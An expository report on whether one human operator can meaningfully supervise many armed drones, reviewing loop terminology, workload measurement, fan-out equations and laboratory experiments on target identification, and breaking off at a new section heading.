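# One operator supervising many armed drones: human capacity and the limits of oversight

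## What it means to supervise a drone swarm

A drone swarm is a set of drones that people direct as a group and that share information and divide tasks among themselves. In an armed swarm, some or all of the drones carry weapons. Software on each drone finds and labels objects in its camera images. This onboard detection means nobody has to watch live video from every drone. One person, the operator, can then supervise many drones by giving them a task, waiting for reports, and deciding what to do about the objects they find.

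Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, distinguish manual control, in which a pilot reads the aircraft's attitude and speed and corrects them, from supervisory control, in which a person enters goals and the automation works out how to reach them. The supervisor needs to know what goal the automation has, what method it is using and whether the results match expectations. Supervisory control is the only real option for large groups. Julie Adams, a robotics researcher, studied the operators of more than 100 vehicles in OFFSET, a swarm programme of the US military research agency DARPA. "A single human can't do that," Adams said of steering each vehicle, in an article from Oregon State University. The operator instead picks a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and makes small adjustments to it. OFFSET calls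 these plays tactics. Each is a predefined group behaviour, such as searching a building, that the operator starts with one command.

### Swarms and salvos

*Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), defines a swarm as a group of robots that adjust their actions to one another to reach a common goal. A light show with a thousand drones may not qualify if each one follows a pre-programmed path and has no information about its neighbours. Experts cited in the study disagree about the minimum size, with some counting two machines as a swarm and others requiring at least 40.

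Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) applies much the same test to the war in Ukraine. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, but this is a large salvo rather than a swarm, because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets among themselves after losses. Drones that fly a synchronised plan without communicating may also look like a swarm from the ground. Ukraine's Styx system, from the company Swarmer, comes closer to a true swarm. Its operator defines the mission and the target area, and the drones divide reconnaissance and strike roles, react to losses and change their routes. The numbers are small, though. Militarnyi speaks of coordinating three, eight or even twenty-five systems, and in August 2026 it judged that neither side had fielded true swarms at scale.

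People make nearly all the important choices in a salvo before launch, so anyone overseeing it can check those choices then. In a swarm, target assignments may change in flight, and the drones may no longer be carrying out the plan the operator approved.

### Why armed forces want one operator for many drones

Staffing limits how many drones a military can fly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping a single Predator, a large US drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. No army could staff cheap drones at anything like that rate, because they are built in such large numbers. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a memorandum from the US Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense), puts the combined output of America's adversaries at millions of unmanned systems a year.

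In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and two partners offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a whole fleet. In DIU's announcement (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said he wanted a human who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He also wanted attacks at greater speed and tempo, and these two aims are in tension. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the programme had moved forward by November, and that its stated aims included reducing operator workload and using cheap drones in mass.

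Radio is the other constraint. An enemy can jam the link, and a drone that needs constant steering is then useless. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a test by the US company Shield AI, describes a workaround in which a V-BAT drone flew high as a relay and passed updated tasks to faster Hornet attack drones when jamming blocked their direct signal from the ground. Bandwidth is limited even without an enemy. Forty live video feeds take about forty times the radio capacity of one, whereas a position and a label take very little. Onboard detection eases both problems by sending less data, but this gives the operator less to look at.

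"One operator" also needs some care as a phrase. One OFFSET team, whose work *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes, organised its people into five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support personnel. The ratio of one person to many drones counts only whoever directs the swarm, and leaves out everyone who plans, repairs, launches and changes batteries. (In Adams's team the "swarm commander" was the operator in the sense used here.)

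### One engagement, from camera image to strike

When a single armed drone searches a road, its onboard software marks an object in the camera image and gives it a label, such as "truck". If the mission plan lists trucks as objects of interest, the drone alerts the operator. The evidence sent with the alert may be live video, a small still image (a detection thumbnail), or just a symbol on a map. The operator judges whether the label is right and whether a strike would be acceptable at that place and moment, then commands the drone to strike or break off.

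How much an operator can judge depends heavily on the evidence they receive. In OFFSET, printed tags stood in for hostile fighters, non-combatants and explosive devices. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that software on the vehicle read a tag, matched its number against a table, and sent the tag's identity and estimated position to the operator's virtual-reality display. The display drew an icon with a ring around it to show the range of the threat. The operator therefore received the software's conclusion about the target. Relying on this conclusion is reasonable when the target is a tag designed for software to read, but much less so when it is a truck half hidden by trees.

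The end of the sequence can be very short. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian rendering of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration by the drone software company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's picture of an old British tank, selected five patches of pixels, lifted a red cover and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew themselves, each locked onto its own patch and ready to follow if the tank moved. They covered 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. A person had found the target and chosen the aim points. But at an illustrative speed of 20 metres per second, the flight would take ten seconds, and an order to abort would have to reach the drones in that time.

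The same operator might instead supervise forty drones. The figures in this example are invented, except for the software's accuracy. If each drone sends an alert every ten minutes, one drone produces six alerts an hour, and the operator has plenty of time for each. Forty drones produce 240 an hour, or one every 15 seconds. If a proper look takes 20 seconds, the operator clears three alerts a minute while four arrive, and after half an hour thirty are waiting. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), an experiment in which one person worked with four simulated drones, set the software to correctly label about 92% of the objects it found. At that rate, a single drone sends one wrong label roughly every two hours, and forty send about nineteen an hour.

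The operator may also know less about each scene. Someone who has followed one drone along a road has already seen the school it passed and the people who got out of a truck. With forty drones, the operator may first see a place when an alert comes in. Some aircraft may also be out of contact when the operator needs them. Adams and colleagues report that OFFSET's vehicles periodically lost contact because their radio network needed a clear line of sight to the base station.

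### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe who decides to strike. With a human in the loop, the system strikes only after a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the system can strike without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes similar definitions from the legal debate.

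Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, divide the range more finely, into five levels. A person may select the target and start the attack; choose among targets that a program suggests; approve a target that a program has selected; or supervise a program that selects and attacks, with the power to abort. At the fifth level, the program acts alone. "In the loop" covers the first three levels, even though a person can approve a program's choice with a glance but has to look at the scene to search it for a target.

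Aviation has two terms for the middle of the scale: management by consent, in which the machine acts only if the operator approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects. Olson and Wuennenberg, who take the terms from a scale by Charles Billings, explain them with collision avoidance. Under management by consent, a drone needs approval before it swerves, so its operator needs enough information and time to make an informed decision, which research suggests may be hard under time pressure. Under management by exception, the drone swerves at once, and the operator can intervene afterwards if the manoeuvre was a mistake. Olson and Wuennenberg warn that management by exception may demand more of the operator, who has to recognise what the system is doing, and why, without a request as a prompt.

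Nobody can reverse a strike, so a veto is useful only during the veto window, the time between the alert and the last moment at which the strike can be stopped. If the operator is busy, confused or cut off, a system that needs the operator's consent holds its fire, but a system managed by exception attacks because nobody has vetoed the strike.

Even the meaning of "on the loop" is unsettled. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for the US military, uses the phrase for operations too fast or too large to manage manually. In these operations, people are not expected to monitor or intervene before the automation makes an error, though they may be able to switch it off or change its behaviour later. A commander who hears "a human is on the loop" could reasonably picture someone ready to stop each bad strike, but there is no such person in the report's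 sense of the phrase.

A single label can also mislead because one aircraft may navigate by itself and still need permission to fire. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that a human had drawn. Drawing the map limits where the drone may attack, but it is not approval of a particular strike and does not give anyone the power to veto one.

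### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness, as the psychologist Mica Endsley defines it and the National Academies adopt it, has three levels. They are perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what is likely to come next. An operator may perceive a truck in a thumbnail but fail to comprehend that it is collecting the wounded, and so fail to project who will be standing beside it when the weapon arrives. Adding displays does not necessarily help. Olson and Wuennenberg cite studies in which people scanning their instruments were relatively poor at noticing that automation was doing the wrong thing, especially if they missed the error in their first check after entering a command.

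Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's mental and physical resources. Researchers expect performance to fall when workload rises above a certain level, called overload. Underload, or having too little to do, can also hurt performance because attention drifts. Workload is one limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at the same time, but the two are only loosely related because a person with spare capacity can take on more work and perform just as well.

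The usual measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. The score is a weighted average of these six ratings. The questionnaire is inexpensive and widely accepted, but people rate the task as a whole after it ends, so the score can hide short periods of heavy workload. In a hypothetical half-hour task, 28 quiet minutes and two frantic ones may produce a moderate score, even though the operator is most likely to make a mistaken strike in those two minutes.

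Workload ratings given during the task are closer in time to the workload they measure. In OFFSET's final exercise, an experimenter said a single word, such as "cognitive", about every ten minutes, and the operator answered with a number from 1 to 7. These prompts interrupt the operator, and the ratings can still miss a busy spell between prompts.

Sensors can estimate workload without interrupting the operator. Adams and colleagues fitted the operator with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up the rate, pitch and loudness of speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Their algorithm used 30-second stretches of these signals to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 25 or less counting as underload and 60 or more as overload. Stress also raises heart rate, so the algorithm combined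 several signals to reduce its effect on the estimate. The lack of eye tracking was a bigger limitation, because visual workload is the most important component to measure in an operator whose main job is to look at images. No eye tracker would fit with the virtual-reality headset, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from an existing model.

Workload also depends on how many drones the operator was watching just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload. When the group shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than when it had stayed at that smaller size, as if some of the earlier strain remained,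 but their accuracy hardly changed. After changes of eight or more drones, this effect disappeared, but accuracy fell when the group grew. Spotting a missing dot is very different from judging a target, and the participants were members of the public at home. Still, real swarms lose and gain aircraft all the time, so a workload score for "twenty drones" may be a poor guide to workload in the minute after ten more have joined.

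None of these instruments records whether the operator was right. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants reported less workload when the software confirmed its own labels and they could only veto them than when they classified every object themselves. But they also left the largest share of the software's wrong labels uncorrected in the veto mode. A low workload rating may therefore mean that the operator is coping well or that they have stopped checking.

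Whether one person can supervise forty armed drones therefore depends on four questions. Can the operator attend to an alert when it arrives, with thirty-nine other aircraft in the air? Does the evidence show enough to tell a target from something that resembles one? Will the operator judge that evidence independently, or go along with the label? Can the operator's refusal reach the drone in time?

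## How many robots one person can handle: the fan-out models

The operator in the forty-drone example could not keep up with the alerts. Each drone needs attention once every 600 seconds and a proper look takes 20 seconds, so the operator could handle at most 600 / 20 = 30 drones. This maximum is the fan-out.

Researchers in human–robot interaction have been refining this division since the early 2000s, mostly with simulated robots in mazes. Much of the difficulty comes from its two inputs. The time a robot can go without attention depends partly on its supervisor, and the time an interaction takes depends partly on the number of other robots.

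### The basic equation

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed that

FO = AT / IT

where FO is fan-out, AT is activity time and IT is interaction time. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with one robot before turning to the next. Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, until it stops, finishes or gets a new command.

Activity time is not quite the same as neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. An operator who doubts a robot's odometer may watch it all the way to its next turn, and the robot is then active but not neglected. Olsen and Wood connect the two quantities through the overlap, O, which is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also working:

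AT = O × IT + NT

A car is almost always moving while its driver steers it, so its overlap is about 1. Its neglect time is tiny, so its activity time roughly equals its interaction time. The equation therefore correctly gives a fan-out of one car per driver. A factory robot does nothing while people set it up, so its overlap is 0, but it may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out is very high.

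Substituting this expression for AT gives

FO = (O × IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + O

and when the robot works throughout the interaction (O = 1),

FO = NT / IT + 1

Most later work uses this last form. NT / IT is the number of other robots the operator can attend to before the original one needs attention again, and the 1 is the original robot.

In an invented example, a drone can search for 90 seconds without attention, and each interaction takes 10 seconds. If the drone keeps searching during the interaction, the overlap is 1 and the fan-out is 90/10 + 1, or 10. If it stops searching and hovers, the overlap is 0 and the fan-out is 9. The operator can still attend to ten drones every 100 seconds, but one of them is always idle. Overlap therefore changes the fan-out by at most one robot, and the ratio of neglect time to interaction time determines nearly all of it.

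Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), had already reached the same form by asking what fraction of a person's time one robot takes. They call this fraction robot attention demand, and fan-out is its reciprocal. In the illustration, robot attention demand is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%.

### What fills the interaction time

Olsen and Wood think interaction time has at least four parts. The operator has to review all the robots and pick the one that needs attention next (monitoring and selection), recall what that robot was meant to do and what has gone wrong (context switching), work out what it should do now (problem solving), and enter the command (command expression). Ordinary desktop software mostly involves the last two. Olsen and Wood found that when one person operates several robots, entering commands is a minor part of the total.

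For the operator of an armed drone, context switching would include finding out what is around the truck in the thumbnail. This probably takes longer as the drones spread over more varied places, and monitoring takes longer with every drone added. An interaction time measured with one drone therefore can't be applied to forty. If the interaction time in the illustration rises from 10 to 15 seconds as the team grows, the fan-out drops from 10 to 7.

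### The plateau in performance

The most direct way to find the fan-out is to keep adding robots and measure performance on the task, such as the time needed to find every target. Performance should improve until the operator has no attention to spare, then level off. Olsen and Wood call this the fan-out plateau. Robots added beyond that point don't improve performance, and they can reduce it if they still demand attention.

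To find a plateau that they suspect lies between 4 and 12 robots, researchers have to test a series of team sizes, with many runs at each because people and tasks vary. A realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours. To avoid this testing, Olsen and Wood gave each person more robots than anyone could reasonably use and measured the average number active over the whole task. The surplus robots distract the operator, so this average is only an estimate of the plateau.

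A task may also have too little work for all the robots an operator could handle. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they crowded each other and the measured fan-out was low, so Olsen and Wood spread them around the edge.

### Why Olsen and Wood gave up on measuring neglect time

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time as a property of the robot alone. They placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times did not fit the fan-out equation, and videotapes of people using the robots showed that the times were consistently too long. People who saw a robot heading for a dead end redirected it before it got there. They also did not trust the robots to sort out small problems, so they set nearer goals than the robots could have managed. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how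 much of a robot's activity overlapped with the user's attention.

Activity time avoids these problems because it is the time from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. But it no longer measures the robot alone, since a nervous user who keeps intervening will shorten it.

Interaction time was even harder to measure, because most of the interaction happens in the user's head. Olsen and Wood instead calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out (AT / FO), and called the result "interaction effort" to avoid claiming that it was a true time. This gave them a way to test the equation. If people use the same interface to control robots of different ability, interaction effort should stay the same while activity time and fan-out rise together.

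They tried this with three kinds of simulated robot, in groups of eight people who searched mazes with 18 robots for 10 targets. In earlier sessions, some paid students had simply put in the time and collected their money. Olsen and Wood then turned the trials into races with cash prizes, and fan-out went up. The races gave these average fan-outs:

| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
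|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce: deflects off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan: finds a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

In the mazes with 35% obstacles and the full display, interaction effort was 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88 for the three robots, with no statistically significant difference. That supports the equation, although finding no significant difference in 64 runs is fairly weak evidence that none exists. The planning robot's fan-out also nearly doubled when the maze had fewer obstacles. Fan-out therefore depends on the setting as well as the robot, so a figure measured in open desert would be a poor guide to fan-out in a town.

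On the small display, which forced people to scroll, interaction effort rose by 46% for the simple robot and by about 25% for the other two. The equation could not account for that difference, because all three robots had the same interface. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that people with barely more than one robot running spent their time entering commands and planned very little.

A last set of races varied the robots' speed. As the bouncing robot's speed increased fivefold, its fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. The fall in interaction effort would be expected if monitoring and context switching take less time when fewer robots are running. Oddly, the results also show that slowing a robot down raises its fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that a slower robot takes longer to reach a point where it needs help, but also takes longer to reach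 the target.

### Measuring neglect tolerance

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, found a way to measure neglect time with human participants. Each participant guided a simulated robot through a maze for as long as they liked and then clicked a button to leave it. The software kept them away from that robot for a set period of between 5 and 60 seconds, while they guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. Forty people took part in a total of 120 ten-minute sessions.

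The researchers measured how fast the robot approached its goal, as a share of its progress at top speed on the best route. This gave them one curve for how performance falls while the person neglects the robot and another for how it recovers once the person turns back to it. The person first needs a moment to see what the robot is doing, so recovery is delayed, and performance may keep falling until then.

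To turn the curves into numbers, the researchers choose the lowest performance they will accept. Neglect time is how long the operator can stay away without performance falling below that threshold, allowing for the slow start to the recovery. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore performance. Crandall and colleagues call this pair of times the robot's neglect tolerance. A stricter threshold shortens the neglect time, so a drone's fan-out depends on the threshold chosen. A manufacturer's claim that one person can run twenty drones means little without the threshold the drones have to meet.

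How well a robot performed without attention depended heavily on how people controlled it. Robots steered by joystick needed almost constant attention to keep up even a modest average performance. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots given a series of waypoints were still performing at about 40% of capacity, while those steered by joystick or given instructions only for the next junction had dropped to zero or close to it.

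Crandall and colleagues repeated the measurement with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris during the neglect periods. Waypoint control still tolerated neglect better, but it was no longer better overall. The robot's position estimates were inaccurate, so a waypoint on the map did not always match the right place in the building. A drone that loses satellite navigation would have a similar problem, so neglect times measured in a simulator may overestimate how long it can be neglected.

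The method also applies to mixed teams. A team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. In a hypothetical team of ten drones, nine might each tolerate 90 seconds of neglect and the tenth only 30. If each interaction took 10 seconds, the operator could attend to only three other drones before the tenth needed help again. The average neglect time is 84 seconds, which would suggest a fan-out of about nine, but the team is not feasible because the tenth drone cannot wait while the operator deals with the other nine.

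Crandall and colleagues then used measurements from 13 people to predict how well one person would manage three robots, and compared the predictions with the results of 24 others. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes with less capable robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any target, so people stationed the robots in different areas and ignored those with nothing nearby. This was a sensible response to a very heavy workload, and a parked robot in a maze does no harm, but ignoring an armed drone is riskier if it can strike without approval.

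### Adding the time drones spend waiting

The equations so far assume that a robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time, which a drone spends needing attention it has not yet received, along with the delay while the operator works on its problem. They distinguish three sources:

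- **Interaction (WTI):** the operator is dealing with the drone but has not yet solved its problem.
- **Queueing (WTQ):** the operator is busy with another drone.
- **Lost situation awareness (WTSA):** the operator has not noticed that the drone needs anything.

Their revised formula is

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

where WT is the sum of all the queueing waits and all the waits from lost situation awareness. The brackets after IT do not mean multiplication. They show that interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so WT leaves it out.

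In the earlier illustration, a drone with a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds gave a fan-out of 10. If the drone also waits 8 seconds before each interaction, say 5 in a queue and 3 because the operator has not noticed it, the fan-out falls to 90/(10 + 8) + 1, or 6.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones in an attack on enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or officer cadets. The drones flew themselves. The participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13.

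Three people used each of four versions of the planning display. The most basic was a text table, and another turned the table into a graphical timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and recommendations for avoiding them. In the most automated version, which used management by exception, the software armed and fired weapons by itself when its conditions were met, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

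Lost situation awareness caused most of the drones' waiting time, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of wait only when a drone had a problem and the operator was not doing another task. For example, participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. Most of the waiting therefore happened while the operator was free to help but had not noticed the problem, and adding up the operator's tasks would not reveal this limit.

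Including the waits from the harder sessions reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest drop was for management by exception, where the software did the arming and firing but participants still failed to notice other problems. Unexpectedly, people using the display with recommendations became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but losses this large are hard to dismiss.

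Cummings and Mitchell describe their result as an upper limit on how many drones someone could control, not a forecast, but their formula can set that limit too low because it counts some time twice. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is busy with another. The formula counts some of that time both as waiting for the first drone and as interaction with the second.

The basic equation is too generous in another respect, because it lets the operator be busy all the time. In the illustration, ten drones needing 10 seconds each fill the whole 100-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Limiting the operator's busy time to 70% would reduce the fan-out to seven drones, before accounting for waiting.

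### Testing the equations against an observed limit

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared four methods of predicting fan-out with the fan-out people actually achieved. Twelve participants used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to remove objects from a maze. After eight minutes, the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining sensor data.

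The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but people also left more robots behind with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out between four and six. A good method of estimating fan-out would give that answer whichever team size the measurements came from, and none of the four methods did.

The estimate from counting active robots rose with team size and was about four for the eight-robot team. The estimate from NT / IT + 1 also rose with team size, and fell in the right range only with measurements from six or eight robots. Cummings and Mitchell's formula, which Crandall and Cummings took from the paper before it was published, gave fairly consistent estimates that were too low. The performance curves from the neglect-tolerance study gave three robots in three cases and five in the fourth.

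Neglect time was the main cause. Interaction time differed by only about 2 seconds between the smallest and largest teams, but neglect time rose sharply with team size. People with two robots had time to spare and micromanaged them, whereas people with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it reached its goal. The bigger teams also went after objects deeper in the maze, which took longer. A trial with two drones could therefore understate how many an operator can run, because the operator has no reason to leave either drone alone and the measured neglect time would be too short.

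### Separating the robot's ability from the person's estimate

Michael Goodrich, who had worked on both the 2003 metrics and the neglect-tolerance study, returned to the problem with a group at the University of West Florida. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can operate on its own with how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out. The less accurately people estimate that ability, the further the fan-out they achieve falls below the bound.

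Applying the basic equation, rather than the new model, to the invented drone from before illustrates the effect. The drone can work alone for 90 seconds, so its potential fan-out is 10. An operator who returns after 40 seconds, because they don't trust it for longer, can manage only 40/10 + 1, or 5 drones. If the operator instead believes that each of ten drones can work alone for 150 seconds, every drone will sit idle for the last 60. Each then works for 100 seconds out of every 160, so only about six of the ten are working at any moment.

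This helps explain why the older equations give estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The times Olsen and Wood first measured reflected only what the robot could do, and were too long. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, neglect time ended whenever the operator stepped in, so with small teams of robots it mostly reflected the operator's urge to intervene.

An experimenter has to record both quantities to study them separately. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations modelled on escape rooms, in which a player sends robots to find keys and open locks before time runs out. In the simpler one, the player deals with one robot at a time and estimates how long it will work independently. The player cannot watch the robots continuously and sees only their projected paths and countdown timers based on the estimates.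 The robots move in straight lines at a known speed, so the software can calculate how long each one can actually work independently.

The later simulation adds walls, traffic and queues of tasks. A player may interrupt a robot before it has finished, so the software has to estimate part of the robot's self-sufficient time. It adds the time the robot has already worked alone to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. Heavy traffic can make this estimate wrong.

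*Fan-Out Revisited* found that its new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson confirmed the improvement in a new setting with more uncertainty in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025). They also found that their model, unlike the older ones, has an upper bound once they correct for measurement error. In NT / IT + 1, for instance, fan-out grows without limit as the interaction time approaches zero.

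Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports three experiments in which the new model did significantly better than the old ones. It also extends the model to robots that take commands as a group, which gives the operator a poorer view of each robot and less control over it. Perkins concludes that the number of robots a person can handle depends on how well the robots' ability matches the person's way of dividing attention, not on autonomy alone. So far, the support for the model comes from the people who devised it. If they are right, more capable drones will not raise the fan-out much until operators learn how long they can safely leave each one unattended.

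### Busy robots and correct decisions

All these models treat the robots as doing independent jobs that each need separate attention, so they fit poorly with a swarm, whose drones divide tasks among themselves. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) also criticises the usual metric for assuming ideal conditions. Real alerts bunch together, for instance when several drones fly over the same convoy, and an average neglect time does not show the resulting queue.

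A more serious omission for armed drones is that fan-out counts the robots kept working but does not measure whether they are doing the right thing. Crandall and Cummings point out that the number of active robots does not show whether they are "gainfully employed". In the escape-room simulations, any activity counts as acceptable performance. A drone that follows an ambulance because its software has labelled the ambulance a military truck is just as active as one that follows the right vehicle.

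These measures do not capture success, as their developers knew. Olsen and Goodrich list task effectiveness separately from fan-out, and note that a robot's progress at a given moment can be misleading, as when it moves quickly towards its target down a dead end. Crandall and Cummings estimated how often participants attended to the robot that most needed them, and found that their choices got worse as the team grew. The best team size also depends on the penalty for mistakes. Participants gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot left behind, and Crandall and Cummings note that the best number of robots would change if robots and objects had different values. If the penalty for each wrong strike were heavy enough, the best number of armed drones could be well below the plateau.

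More autonomy raises fan-out too, even when it takes decisions away from the operator. A drone that can strike without approval does not need the operator's attention at every target, so its neglect time is longer and its fan-out is higher. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, management by exception had the smallest loss of capacity. But the experiment measured delays, so it does not show whether participants would have vetoed a strike on the wrong target.

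Careless operators also get higher fan-out scores. Crandall and Cummings observe that measuring efficiency by interaction time implies that shorter interactions are better, which is not always true. In the example at the start of this section, an operator who properly examines each alert for 20 seconds has a fan-out of 30. If the same operator glances at each thumbnail for 5 seconds and agrees with the label, the fan-out is 600/5, or 120. Those 120 drones would send 720 alerts an hour, and if the software is right 92% of the time, about 58 of those alerts would have the wrong label.

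## Laboratory experiments on operators identifying targets with several drones

Researchers test whether an operator with several drones picks the right targets by planting known targets in a video or simulation and varying the number of drones. They count hits (targets the operator marks), misses, and false alarms (other objects the operator marks as targets). The literature is small. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, in *How many Robots is too many?*, searched for work since 2000 on one person controlling several robots of any kind. Only 35 of the 658 records they found met the criteria for their review.

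### Watching several videos at once

The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested the most basic version of the job, in which people watch video and mark targets but do not fly anything. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes a series of experiments at an air base in Ohio. In one, 24 civilian and military employees watched one, two or four one-minute clips side by side, filmed by a small drone from 150 feet. They had photographs of six targets to look for and no help from software. They also had to count the vehicles, buildings and other man-made objects they saw.

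Participants found about 75% of the targets regardless of the number of videos, but false alarms rose from 1.37 per person with one video to 4.83 with four. Four videos contain four times as much footage, so people did not make more false alarms per minute of video. But each person had only about four real targets to find, however many videos they watched. With four videos, the average person therefore found about three targets and wrongly marked nearly five other objects, so if each mark had been a request to strike, most of the requests would have been mistakes.

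Carretta and colleagues suspected the hit rate had held steady because the clips were short and had few targets, so they made the next test busier. Eighteen people watched five-minute simulated flights over city streets. Each video showed 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open. Plantz, Warfield and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Aircraft Video*, returned to real footage and had 16 people watch one or four videos, each five minutes long.

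| Experiment | Videos | Targets found | False alarms (average) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage, one minute | 1 | about 75% | 1.37 | not measured |
| | 2 | about 75% | 2.16 | not measured |
| | 4 | about 75% | 4.83 | not measured |
| Simulated streets, five minutes | 1 | 97.5% | very few | 10.8 |
| | 2 | 96.0% | very few | 22.6 |
| | 4 | 90.8% | very few | 56.3 |
| Real footage, five minutes | 1 | 78% | 1.40 | 43.4 |
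| | 4 | 68% | 2.56 | 54.8 |

Each video of the simulated streets contained ten targets, so the drop from 97.5% to 90.8% meant that people with one video missed about one target in every four flights, while people with four videos missed nearly four in every flight. But people with four videos also found about 36 targets in the time it took someone with one video to find fewer than ten. For a search, that may be a worthwhile trade-off, even with a workload rating five times as high.

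Some participants in the simulated-street experiment had software that drew a box around suspected targets. The better version found nine of the ten targets in each video and wrongly boxed two other vehicles, while the worse one found six and wrongly boxed five. Neither version changed the hit rate or the workload. Carretta and colleagues suggest this was because people were already finding nearly all the targets and still had to scan every video to see the boxes. With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, onboard detection may do little for an operator who keeps watching all the video.

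Some of the ten-point drop in Plantz and colleagues' experiment may come from the footage, which was different in the four-video sessions. Targets in those sessions stayed on screen for an average of 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.12 seconds in the single videos. Time on screen was the best predictor of whether people found a target, and adding the target's size and the number of videos hardly improved the prediction. But short appearances probably also help explain why extra videos cause misses, since a target can appear and disappear while the operator is looking at another window.

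Shrinking the windows did not affect the hit rate, but with four videos, people made an average of 3.25 false alarms with small windows and 1.87 with large ones. They seem to have been largely unaware of their mistakes, since their average confidence in their decisions was about 4.4 out of 5 with one video and 4.3 with four.

### Flying, searching and monitoring together

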